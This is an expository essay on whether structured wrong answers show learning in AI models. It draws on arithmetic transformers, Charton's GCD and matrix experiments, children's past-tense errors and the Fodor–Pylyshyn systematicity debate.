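# Structured wrong answers: whether they count as learning, and how to measure partial generalisation in AI models

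## A model that adds three-digit numbers and meets four-digit ones

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's ability to answer correctly on inputs that were not in its training data. An input is in distribution if it comes from the same population as the training data. For a model trained on some sums of three-digit numbers, other sums of three-digit numbers are in distribution. An input is out of distribution if it differs from the training data in a definable way, such as length, so a sum of four-digit numbers is out of distribution for this model. Researchers commonly score answers to both kinds of input by exact match, which gives 1 to a fully correct answer and 0 to any other.

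Exact-match scoring counts all wrong answers the same. But some models, when tested outside their training distribution, consistently give wrong answers that follow a rule or match parts of the right answer. Researchers disagree on whether these answers show usable knowledge or only a limit, and on how to measure partial generalisation. Much of the evidence comes from arithmetic, where the right answer is always known and a computer can generate as many test problems as needed.

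### The three-digit adder

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest case in *It Ain't That Bad*, where they trained very small GPT-style models from scratch. These models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and they produce their output one symbol at a time, each based on all the symbols before it. Here the only symbols were the ten digits. A three-layer model learned addition, and a six-layer model learned multiplication.

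The adder's training set held 10,000 sums of numbers below 1,000, about 1% of the million possible pairs, and the multiplier's held 50,000 products. All numbers were padded with zeros to a fixed length, and the answer was written backwards, units first, because models learn faster that way. So 349 + 705 = 1,054 became 00349, 00705 and 450100, in one unbroken string. A four-digit number therefore puts a non-zero digit in a place that held only zeros during training, without making the input longer.

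Xu and colleagues tested each model on 10,000 new problems within the training range and 10,000 with longer operands, of up to five digits. Accuracy reached about 100% on problems within the training range but stayed at 0% on the longer ones throughout training.

Other researchers had reported the same collapse. Xu and colleagues went on to look at the wrong answers themselves. The sum of 1,349 and 2,705 is 4,054, and the model gave 1,054, which is 349 + 705. The product of 3,128 and 4,256 is 13,312,768, and the model gave 32,768, which is 128 × 256. They then ran through every pair of numbers below 10,000, a hundred million pairs for each operation. In every case the adder's output equalled

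(a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000),

where "a mod 1000" is the remainder after dividing a by 1000, in other words its last three digits. The multiplier's output equalled the corresponding product.

This formula explains both the 100% and the 0%. If a = 1000A + a′ and b = 1000B + b′, where a′ and b′ are the last three digits of each number, the true sum exceeds the model's output by exactly 1000(A + B). When both numbers are below 1,000, A and B are zero and the answer is right. If either number has a fourth digit, the answer is at least 1,000 too low, so exact-match accuracy is zero. Xu and colleagues call this behaviour "equivalence generalization" and describe it in terms of equivalence classes, where all pairs with the same a′ and b′ form one class and receive the same answer. For numbers below 10,000, each class contains a hundred pairs, and the answer is right for only one of them.

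The adder carries a 1 into the thousands place but adds nothing else there. Its formula is easy to confuse with (a + b) mod 1000, which would drop the carry and turn 349 + 705 into 54.

When Xu and colleagues varied the thousands digit of the input in their worked examples, the probability that the model assigned to each possible output digit also hardly changed.

They then varied the set-up. Writing the answers in the usual order, units last, made training take about seven times as long but did not change the rule. The rule also held for test numbers up to ten million. In two further runs, either the units digit or the tens digit was zero in all the training numbers and non-zero in the test. The scores were again 100% and 0%, and the outputs were again correct sums of the wrong numbers. For example, a model whose training numbers all ended in zero adds 357 as if it were 350. These two runs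 are the most telling checks because they show that the problem is not simply an inability to handle large numbers. The model can ignore a digit in any position, provided that digit never varied in training. Why this happens is a question for the theory of the different rule.

Xu and colleagues also tried three model sizes and larger training sets of 20,000 and 50,000 sums. With enough training, the share of outputs that matched the rule approached 100% in every case. They took this as a sign that the result might extend to large language models, but three very small models are weak evidence for that.

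The paper calls the wrong output "not so bad". It argues that although the result shows the models' limits, they have still acquired useful information and shown some degree of learning. The evidence for the rule is about as strong as it could be, because it comes from a complete check. The evidence that the information is useful is weaker, since nobody in the study used a wrong answer for anything.

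The layout also partly explains why the rule is so tidy. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained an even smaller model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, in the form 49+07=056. It got 92% of them right. Shintani then wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, which shifted the digits' positions without changing the numbers' values. Exact match fell to 0.08%. Training on both layouts raised exact match on the wider one to 44%.

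Genuine three-digit sums then exposed another fault. The hundreds digit of the answer behaved as if it only showed whether a carry had arrived, which is all it does in sums of two-digit numbers. More ordinary training data did not change this, but examples aimed at the carry did. Exact match was close to zero for both the layout fault and the carry fault, so the score alone could not distinguish them. The three-digit adder has only the carry fault, because its fixed layout never moves a digit.

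Current frontier models do such sums easily. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, found that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each solved 20 out of 20 sums at lengths of 10, 30 and 100 digits. Researchers still study small models because they choose every training example and so know exactly which inputs are new to the model. Xu and colleagues point out that researchers do not know what data went into a model like GPT-4 or Llama.

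### Two ways of being partly right

A model generalises partially when, outside its training distribution, it handles only some classes of input correctly or gets only some parts of each answer right. These two cases need different measurements.

Success by class means that the model gets some kinds of input entirely right and others entirely wrong. For example, in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) consider models trained only on sums in which at least one number has exactly n digits. They argue mathematically, with supporting experiments, that such a model with a common way of encoding position will get sums of shorter numbers right and sums of longer numbers wrong, even though both are out of distribution.

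The line between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong can be much less obvious than length. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, each up to a million. With the numbers written in base 10, the model answered correctly for 13 of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100, all of them products of powers of 2 and 5. For any other pair, it gave the largest of those 13 that divided both numbers. It answered 5 when the greatest common divisor was 15, and 10 when it was 30. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, report the same pattern in a harder task from number theory, with near-perfect accuracy on whole classes of input and less than 1% on all the rest. Both studies drew their main tests from the same range of numbers as the training data,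 so they show that success depends on the class of input, but not that this pattern extends to numbers outside that range.

Success by part means that each answer is right in some places and wrong in others. The three-digit adder shows this when it receives four-digit numbers. Its error is always a multiple of 1,000, so the last three digits of its answer are always correct. Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, found a similar but less regular pattern in a model that they extended to 20-digit sums. When the model was wrong, it usually got only a few digits wrong, mostly the first one or two. Almost all of its failures came on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row.

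Exact match measures success by class well if the researcher reports it for each class. An overall average of 37% might mean that the model is right about a third of the time on everything, or always right on about a third of the inputs. For success by part, exact match is zero on every input, so detecting it requires partial credit, which is any score that rewards an answer for being partly right or close. The amount of credit the adder receives varies greatly with the score the researcher chooses.

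### Four claims in one phrase

A structured error is a wrong answer that can be predicted from the input by a stated rule. A random error varies from trial to trial, or follows no rule that anyone can state. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with random errors, whose mistakes on 100-digit sums showed no systematic pattern. A near miss is a wrong answer that is close to the right one by a named measure. The measure needs to be named because an answer can be close by one measure and far off by another. The adder's answer of 1,054 differs from the correct sum, 4,054, in only one digit out of four, but it is too small by almost three quarters.

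People who call a model's errors structured often mean more than the definition covers. They may be making four separate claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence of the others.

The simplest claim is that the errors are predictable from the input. This can be measured by rule fit, the share of a model's outputs, right and wrong, that a proposed rule reproduces exactly. For the three-digit adder, rule fit is 100% on all pairs below 10,000. Few results are that clean. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several large language models, since replaced by newer ones, on 10,000 sums of up to 100 digits. In one type of error, the model misaligned the two numbers, and in another it mishandled a borderline carry, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. Together, these two types accounted for 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of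 Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. But the borderline carries failed much as if each had a set chance of going wrong, so a reader can usually identify the mistake afterwards but could not have predicted which column would fail.

Saying that errors carry information about the right answer is a stronger claim than saying that they are predictable. One of Charton's models, which received its numbers in base 997, was right only when the greatest common divisor was 1. By the rule Charton found, it must answer 1 for almost every pair, so its errors are perfectly predictable but give no information about the right answer. Its accuracy was still 61.3%, because about that share of random pairs have no larger common divisor. Accuracy therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, the score that a simple predictor gets without having learned what the test is about.

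Wrong answers can also carry information when the full rule behind them is unknown. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small language models nearly 17,000 multiplications. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times. In 92.7% of those cases, the wrong and right digits were both odd or both even. Chance would give 44.4%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right one's parity. This pattern isn't enough to predict the wrong digit, but it narrows the candidates for the right one. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models in the same test, so it seems to be specific to the Qwen family rather than a general feature of arithmetic errors.

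A stronger claim is that the same computation produces both the right and the wrong answers. Outputs alone cannot settle this, because two quite different programs can print identical numbers. The adder's nearly unchanged probabilities suggest a single computation, but they don't show what that computation is.

The last claim is that someone can use the errors, which depends on the person as much as on the model. A user who sees 1,349 + 2,705 = 1,054 can tell at once that the answer is wrong, because the total is smaller than at least one of the numbers being added. This is true of every wrong sum the adder produces, since the last three digits of one number add at most 999, which is less than the thousands dropped from the other. To correct the sum, the user has to know that the model drops the thousands and then add them back, and a user who can do that has little need for the model.

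The later sections test these claims separately, on the adder and on larger systems.

### Three positions

One view is that structured errors are evidence of learning. Charton and Narayanan found that over 90% of their model's failures used the right calculation with the wrong number of steps, and they hold that such a model is better than its accuracy suggests. A second view is that a wrong answer means the model has not learned the rule, even if the mistake is orderly. Bie and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that the language models they tested had not learned a reliable method for addition. A third view is that the model has completely learned a different rule. Xu and colleagues (2024) describe the adder this way, as computing a function that happens to match addition over the range covered by the training data.

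## The view that structured errors are evidence of learning

The first of the three positions is based on the idea that a learner can have some parts of a piece of knowledge without the others. The learner's errors then depend on which parts are missing. On this view, a regular error shows both what the learner knows and what they lack. Linguists and psychologists developed this argument for people learning languages and for children learning arithmetic long before anyone applied it to transformers.

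### Language learners and pupils

Corder (1967), in *The significance of learner's errors*, separated errors from mistakes. A mistake is a slip caused by tiredness, strong emotion or a lapse of memory, and the speaker can usually correct it at once. An error is systematic and reveals the learner's knowledge of the language so far, which Corder calls "transitional competence". In this account, a learner always uses some definite system, even though it isn't yet the right one. A teacher can therefore use errors, but not mistakes, to judge how far the student has come and what remains to be learned.

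Corder also argues that a correct answer can be weaker evidence of learning than a wrong one. In one of his examples, a mother asks whether Billy had his egg cut up at breakfast. The child answers "I showeds him", then "I showed him", then "I seed him", and says "I saw him" only after the mother says "saw". If the child had said "I saw him" straight away, nobody could have known whether the child had learned a rule or was repeating a phrase. The child is unlikely to have copied "seed", because adults don't say it.

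Linguists call it overregularisation when a child adds a regular ending to an irregular word, as in "goed" or "foots". Parents almost never do this, so learning a language must involve more than imitation, as Marcus (1996) points out in *Why do children say "breaked"?*. Experiments with invented verbs lead to the same conclusion. When children are told about a man who likes to "rick" and asked what he did yesterday, they readily answer "ricked", a word they cannot have heard before.

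These well-known errors are infrequent. Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, used transcripts of children's everyday speech to calculate the percentage of each child's past-tense forms of irregular verbs that were overregularised. The median was 2.5%. A later version of the work, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), gives the same median for 11,521 utterances by 83 children. One boy, Abe, had a rate of 23%. He said "went" 113 times, "goed" 53 times and "wented" four times.

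Children use irregular past-tense forms correctly for an extended period before they first make errors like "goed", and these errors begin at about the time they start marking the past tense of regular verbs reliably. Marcus and colleagues explain this with two mechanisms, a memory for irregular forms and a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. Remembering "went" blocks the rule, but if memory fails, the rule applies and the child says "goed". This doesn't fit neatly into Corder's distinction, because the failure of memory is a slip, which Corder would call a mistake, but "goed" shows that the child has the rule.

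Two parts of this account are in dispute. *More overregularizations after all* (2000) argues that overall rates would be low for most children even if they treated the regular form as a genuine alternative. It also finds substantial periods of overregularisation in Abe and two other children, Adam and Sarah. Marcus and colleagues had put the rate in each child's worst month at 50% for Abe, 6% for Adam and 12% for Sarah. The other dispute is whether the errors require a rule. Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, had proposed that a single network could produce both the correct forms and the errors by responding to changes in the proportion of regular verbs it receives. Marcus and colleagues found no link between that proportion and the errors, which counts against this particular explanation, but an error can still look like the product of a rule without being one.

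In arithmetic, the faulty rule can be written down exactly. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, describe a computer system designed to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, which earlier practice might only have identified. They call the underlying faults bugs, by analogy with computer programs. One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top. Faced with 42 − 18, a pupil with this bug takes 2 from 8 to get 6 and 1 from 4 to get 3, and so writes 36 instead of 24.

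The bug determines the size of the error. Suppose the units digit on top is u and the one below it is v, with u smaller than v. The pupil writes v − u where the true calculation contributes u − v, so the answer is too large by 2(v − u). In the example, that is 2 × (8 − 2) = 12. When no column needs borrowing, as in 48 − 12, the same procedure gives the right answer. The units column needs no borrowing for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits.

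This pupil lines up the columns, works through them in order and knows the differences between single digits, and lacks only borrowing. But neither digit of 36 matches the corresponding digit of 24, so marking digit by digit would give this answer no credit. The evidence that the pupil knows most of the procedure comes from identifying the bug, which takes several answers, rather than from how close any one answer is to being correct.

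Brown and Van Lehn report that programs of this kind analysed the work of thousands of students and produced an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. But Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that the various programs written to diagnose subtraction errors failed on about half of the children. A child without a diagnosis might have a bug that the program didn't include, or might not be making consistent errors.

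### Correct parts in the wrong answers of transformers

*What is my math transformer doing?* (Charton, 2022) likewise argues that when a transformer cannot solve a mathematical problem, its answer stays "roughly right" and keeps some of the mathematical properties of the true solution. Critics had suggested that the transformer would invent an absurd solution.

The main test was diagonalisation, a standard problem about matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Here the matrices were square, with five rows and five columns, and symmetric, meaning that the number in row i and column j equals the number in row j and column i. To diagonalise such a matrix M, the model has to find five numbers, called eigenvalues, and a second matrix H. The columns of H are directions in which M only stretches, shrinks or reverses a vector, and the eigenvalues say by how much. The two parts of the answer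 are correct if

HᵀMH = Λ,

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, and Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Theory also says that the columns of H must have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. Charton built none of this theory into the model, which learned only from solved examples. An answer counted as correct if the two sides of the equation agreed to within 5%.

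Charton tested the trained model on 50,000 new matrices, and also looked at a half-trained version and a model for larger matrices:

| Model | Whole answer correct | Eigenvalues within 1% | Rows and columns of H within 1% of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5, fully trained | 92.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 5×5, half-trained | 70% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| 6×6 | 43% | 99.6% | 93.1% |

The 6×6 model got more than half of its answers wrong, but the eigenvalues were wrong in only 0.4% of all cases, so more than 99% of its wrong answers had the right eigenvalues. When the 5×5 model failed, it was usually because its eigenvectors were not perpendicular, as they should have been. At least one angle was off by more than 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) in 90% of the wrong answers, but in only 0.5% of the correct ones.

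Of the two properties in the table, the eigenvalues are the better evidence of learning. The columns of H have length 1 whatever the input is, so a model could get them right just by learning what answers look like. The eigenvalues differ from one matrix to the next, so the model has to work them out from the input. They are also the easier half of the problem, since Charton's models needed about ten times as much data to learn diagonalisation as to learn eigenvalues alone. The 6×6 model's score of 43% covers both a problem it had in effect solved and one it was still failing at. This is good evidence that knowledge has parts and that a model can have one without the other.

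Charton's second example, matrix inversion, is harder to interpret. Multiplying a matrix M by its inverse gives the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In 89.0% of cases, the model's prediction multiplied by M came within 5% of the identity. But in 98.2% of cases, the prediction was within 5% of the true inverse. By this second measure, about 84% of the failures on the first were near misses.

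A predicted inverse can be numerically close to the true inverse and still fail when multiplied by the original matrix. For example, the 2×2 matrix with 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has an inverse with 0.01 and 1 on the diagonal. A prediction of 0.03 and 1 is off by only about 2% of the inverse's total size, but multiplying it by the original matrix gives 3 and 1 on the diagonal instead of 1 and 1. Most of the model's failures were on matrices with this kind of imbalance, which made them predictable. Calling such a prediction roughly right assumes that what matters is how close its entries are to the true inverse, rather than whether it works as an inverse.

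Charton's work on greatest common divisors, described earlier, goes further and gives a complete account of the errors, summing up the models' behaviour in three rules. Two extend the base-10 pattern to any base: a model learns only answers that are products of the primes dividing its base, and when the true answer is not one of these, it gives the largest learned answer that divides the true one. The third is that the model gives the same answer to almost all (99.9%) pairs of numbers with the same greatest common divisor.

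The rules make sense because the last digits of a number show whether it is divisible by factors of the base. In base 2, the model seems to count the zeros at the end of each number and use the smaller count. For example, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100, so they share two final zeros and the model correctly answers 4. But 7 is 111 and 14 is 1110, so they share no final zeros and the model answers 1 instead of 7.

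The way the models improved is the best evidence here that the errors came from a missing part. A model working in base 30 at first got 17 of the greatest common divisors up to 100 right. When it learned to recognise 25, it also began to get 50, 75 and 100 right. When it later learned 8, it also got 24, 40 and 72 right. The rules held throughout training, and each new part corrected a group of errors together because the model could combine it with the parts it already had.

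Because pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer, Charton concludes that the model can tell whether two pairs' greatest common divisors match, and calls this a significant achievement. The rules don't quite support that conclusion, because the base-10 model answers 1 whether the greatest common divisor is 1, 3, 7 or 9, so its answers don't distinguish these cases. A program that only checked final digits for factors of 2 and 5 would also give answers that fit all three rules.

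The training data may also partly explain why the model answers with the largest divisor it has learned. The probability that two random numbers have greatest common divisor k is 6/(π²k²), so 5 is nine times as common as 15. A model that can detect a factor of 5 but not a factor of 3 will therefore be right most often if it answers 5. When Charton trained models on equal numbers of each greatest common divisor, the rules no longer fully held, which is consistent with this explanation. The errors show which factors the model can detect, but how regular they are depends partly on which answers were common in training.

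Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, apply similar reasoning to large language models. They use invented languages, as psychologists use invented verbs, so that the right output cannot have been memorised. They gave five model set-ups a description of each language's rules, without examples, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each set-up. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in all five.

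One rule required the model to add a second, irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". Every model produced some of these double verbs. When a second version of the rule called for verbs with unrelated meanings, the paired verbs became less similar in every model. In some outputs, the ending also appeared on words that are not verbs, as in "togetherqw", and Zimmerman and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had partly internalised the rule.

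That reading is reasonable, but "togetherqw" is weaker evidence of learning than "goed". A child who says "goed" has put the right ending on the right kind of word and missed only an exception. A model that writes "togetherqw" has learned from the prompt that "-qw" goes on the end of words, but in this case has not applied the rule's limit to verbs. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that outputs alone cannot show whether a failure comes from a missing rule or from difficulty producing the right form.

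Their translation tasks show that partial success can depend on what the model can copy. In the first task, the prompt supplied many of the pieces of the correct answer. The researchers scored each output by how closely its short letter sequences matched those in the correct answer, with a maximum of 1. The median scores ran from 0.39 to 0.92, while random strings had a median of 0. In the second task, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. One set-up, Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on, still had a median of 0.65, but the other four had medians of 0.07 or lower, including two at 0. The second task was also harder in other ways, so the lack of material to copy may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model can easily outscore random strings when the prompt supplies many of the pieces of the answer.

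### Whether models meet the conditions that children meet

People accept a child's "goed" as a sign of learning for two reasons. The child's rule gives the right answer for most other verbs, and the child eventually stops making the error. A model should meet both conditions for its structured errors to count as the same kind of evidence.

They often meet the first, at least within the range of their training. The three-digit adder's rule gives the right answer for every pair of numbers below 1,000, and about 99% of those pairs were not in its training set. Charton's base-10 model is right on 84.7% of random pairs. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) found that the larger models could mostly apply the stated grammar of an invented language correctly, but struggled more when its word order was unusual.

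However, the child's rule also works on verbs the child has never met, such as "rick". It is right for most verbs, and the exceptions are scattered among them. The adder's rule is right on every input of the kind the adder was trained on and wrong on every sum that includes a longer number. The subtraction bug is more like the child's rule in this respect, since the pupil can subtract numbers of any length as long as no column needs borrowing.

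The same limit applies to Charton's evidence on matrices. The wrong answers that were "roughly right" came from test matrices from the same distribution as the training matrices. They show that a model can have part of the knowledge it needs for familiar problems, but not that this part carries over to unfamiliar ones.

Charton tested whether models work on kinds of matrix they weren't trained on, using the simpler task of finding eigenvalues alone. The test used seven kinds of 5×5 matrix, which differed in how their eigenvalues were distributed. In four kinds, positive and negative eigenvalues were equally likely, and in the other three, all the eigenvalues were positive. Models trained on any of the three positive kinds scored between 0% and 5% on the four kinds where both signs were equally likely.

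Charton attributes even these few successes to test matrices whose eigenvalues were all positive. If a coin toss decided each of the five signs, one matrix in 32, or about 3%, would have only positive eigenvalues, which roughly matches the models' success rate. So the models had apparently not learned to give fully correct answers for matrices with any negative eigenvalues. Their wrong answers might still have been partly right, for example in the sizes of the eigenvalues but not their signs, but Charton reports only accuracy for these tests.

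Models trained on two of the symmetric kinds, in which very large eigenvalues sometimes occur, did much better, scoring 99% or 100% on all seven. Charton repeated the test with 8×8 matrices, where only about 0.4% of the training matrices in these two kinds had all their eigenvalues positive. The models still scored 100% on one of the positive kinds. This is strong evidence that they had learned something general and were not just interpolating between memorised examples. Because the evidence comes from right answers, it shows that transformers can learn a method that carries over to new kinds of input, but it is little help in judging whether a model that gets such inputs wrong has learned part of that method.

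The second condition, that the learner later corrects the error, depends heavily on what the learner hears or sees afterwards. Children don't seem to need anyone to correct them. Marcus and colleagues quote an exchange in which a child says that a teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. The adult uses "held" in two of the questions that follow, but the child keeps saying "holded". The change isn't quick either. Adam said "feeled" shortly before turning three and was still saying it at five. Hearing the right form seems to help. The more often parents use an irregular past tense, the less often the child overregularises that verb.

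Some of Charton's greatest-common-divisor models also corrected their errors. One model, which received its numbers in base 1000, could correctly identify 13 greatest common divisors after 84 rounds of training, each with 300,000 examples. For the next hundred rounds it seemed to have stopped learning. Then its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds, and by round 220 it could identify 22 divisors. Its earlier errors on multiples of 3 were a stage on the way to the right answer. Like the child, the model had received examples of the right answer throughout its training.

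The adder never had that chance, because its training data had no numbers with more than three digits. Similarly, a child who never heard anyone say "went" would have no obvious reason to stop saying "goed". So the adder's failure to improve on longer numbers reflects its training data at least as much as what it learned.

The adder also differs from the child in that it never produces the right form alongside the wrong one. Abe said "went" about twice as often as "goed", while the adder followed its rule on all hundred million pairs that Xu and colleagues checked. By Corder's definition, its wrong sums are errors in the full sense, because they show exactly which system it is using. But Corder called that system transitional because the students he described were still learning, and the adder's system would be transitional only if further training moved it towards addition.

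## The view that a wrong answer means the rule was not learned

People who hold the second position think that a learner who handles some cases of a rule but not others of the same kind has not learned the rule, however orderly the mistakes. They reject the first position's assumption that knowledge of a rule can come in parts. The best-known argument for their view comes from the philosophy of mind and was directed at neural networks.

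### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compared two accounts of the mind. The connectionist account describes the mind as a network. In the classical account, people build thoughts out of symbols, much as they build sentences out of words. They argued that only the classical account explains why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They called this property systematicity, meaning that whoever can handle one combination of parts can handle every other combination of the same kind.

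A symbol system represents "John saw Mary" as a relation with two slots, saw(John, Mary). It builds this from the relation, the two names and a way of putting names into slots, and it can build saw(Mary, John) from the same parts. A network that learns from examples may instead represent each sentence by a separate pattern, so it could represent one sentence but not the other.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example of a language with only four sentences. A speaker could store all four as a list and never make a mistake. But a list could just as easily have three entries, so it doesn't explain why every speaker knows all four.

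The original argument is therefore about explanation rather than test scores. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but thought it would do so by implementing a symbol system. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, describes this as a dilemma for connectionists, who either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by giving up their alternative to symbols. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, an essay in Minds and Machines, criticises the argument as an invalid inference to the best explanation. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, list two common replies, that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed and that people can be less so. They still see a gap between networks and people, but a smaller one than ever.

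The second position goes further than Fodor and Pylyshyn did by treating a lack of systematicity as proof that the learner lacks the rule. The three-digit adder is a good case for this. It adds 1 and 2 correctly in the units, tens and hundreds columns but ignores the same digits in the thousands column. Column addition is the same operation in every column, so a model that can add in only some columns seems to have a separate ability for each one, like the speaker with a list of sentences.

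People make mistakes with rules they know, though. English speakers struggle to understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which follows the rules of English grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory, and point out that people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper. A wrong answer is therefore evidence against knowledge of the rule only if no such limit explains it. No obvious limit explains the adder's mistakes, because its fixed layout makes a four-digit sum as long as a three-digit one.

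### A network that makes people's mistakes

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, responded to Fodor and Pylyshyn by giving people and a neural network the same test. The test used a small invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Other words are instructions. "Fep" shows the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red.

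Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new sentences. They were right 80.7% of the time, and many of their errors followed one of two patterns. In the first, they gave each word one circle, as if every word named a colour, so "dax fep" became a red circle and one of another colour. This made up 24.4% of all errors. In the second, they kept the circles in the order of the words, answering red, blue for "dax kiki lug". This made up 23.3% of the errors on sentences with "kiki".

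Lake and Baroni then asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of similar sentences without any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in word order throughout. People seem to bring these expectations to the task and fall back on them when they haven't worked out an instruction. The structure in their errors reflects what they expect of languages in general more than what they have learned about "fep" or "kiki".

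The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small languages, each with its own meanings for the words. For each language, the network received some examples and had to interpret new sentences. This method is called meta-learning because it trains the network to learn from examples. They then fixed the parameters and gave the network the language from the human test, which had not appeared in training.

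The best of the trained networks got every sentence right when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni sampled answers from the network's probabilities instead, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure. Of its errors, 56.3% gave each word one circle, and of its errors on sentences with "kiki", 13.8% kept the word order. The same kind of transformer, trained in the ordinary way on only the 14 examples, got nothing right in any of ten attempts.

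The resemblance between the network's errors and people's is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lake and Baroni put human-like errors into the training data. About 20% of the answers the network was trained to give came from a procedure designed to imitate human mistakes. Half of these answers gave each word one circle, and the other half applied the language's rules with some parts possibly swapped. A symbolic program with the same mistakes built in predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The experiment shows that one network can combine systematic answers with human-like errors, but these errors reveal little about how it reaches its right answers.

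Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that networks have often failed tests of systematic behaviour because their training neither rewarded it nor let them practise it. The adder fits this explanation, since nothing in its training rewarded it for using the thousands digit. But the adder still didn't learn to add in that column, and the missing reward only explains why.

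Practice also had limits. On two standard tests of systematic generalisation, Lake and Baroni's method brought the error rate below 1% for new words and new combinations of known words. The error rate was 100% on the parts that required longer outputs or new sentence structures.

### Small changes that break the network

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, so it had not been trained to make errors. They report failures at three levels.

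The first level is within a single language. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 new sentences in the language from the human test and tried each with every assignment of colours to words. The network was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. They looked closely at one sentence, which in the words above would be "dax blicket lug kiki lug fep". The examples had shown "lug" only on its own. The right answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red, and the network gave the equivalent in 46% of cases. Also accepting answers that fit a second possible reading of the sentence raises the figure to 70%.

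The network had succeeded on a very similar sentence, with "lug" in place of "dax". Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little unfair, because the right answer to the easier sentence is six blue circles, which a network would still get right if it confused the order of the parts. The 25 sentences that the network never got right are better evidence that it had learned the language unevenly.

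The second level concerns details that would make little difference to someone who had learned the rule, such as which colour a word means or the order of the examples. On the same difficult sentence, the network was right 62% of the time when the word that had been shown only on its own meant green, but 16% of the time when it meant yellow. Changing the order of the examples raised the figure for yellow to 41%.

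At the third level, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the rules themselves. The network could learn an instruction that meant "repeat n times" when n was between 2 and 8, though less well towards the upper end. It failed when n was 1 or 9. The instructions in its training had always produced between two and eight circles, so a limit on the length of its answers might explain the failure at 9, but not the failure at 1, where it only had to return a single circle. In another test, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any instructions that produced four circles. It then couldn't reliably learn "repeat 4 times", although it had been trained on both shorter and longer outputs.

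The adder likewise ignores any column whose digit never varied in training, even if it can add the columns on either side. A failure in the middle of the range is stronger evidence that the learner lacks the rule than a failure at the end, because the learner can handle something longer.

Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new sentences. They strongly suspect that people would do better, which seems likely for "repeat 4 times". But people also got about one sentence in five wrong in the original study. They add that even a perfect score would not meet the original challenge, because Lake and Baroni don't explain why their training should produce systematic behaviour. If that is right, no set of outputs can show that a model has the rule, and the question is about its internal workings.

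Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also doubt that the network is systematic, but they pay more attention to the form of its errors. They found that 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside to evaluate the network used combinations of instructions that had appeared in training with different words. High scores on those languages could therefore come partly from memory. On its worst language, the network answered only 41% of the questions correctly. One of its mistakes was to treat a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", which may have caused the confusion.

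Judging by its file name, the network they tested was the one trained partly on deliberate errors, so some inconsistency was expected. But Lake and Baroni made only about a fifth of its training answers wrong, which would not lower its score nearly as far as 41%.

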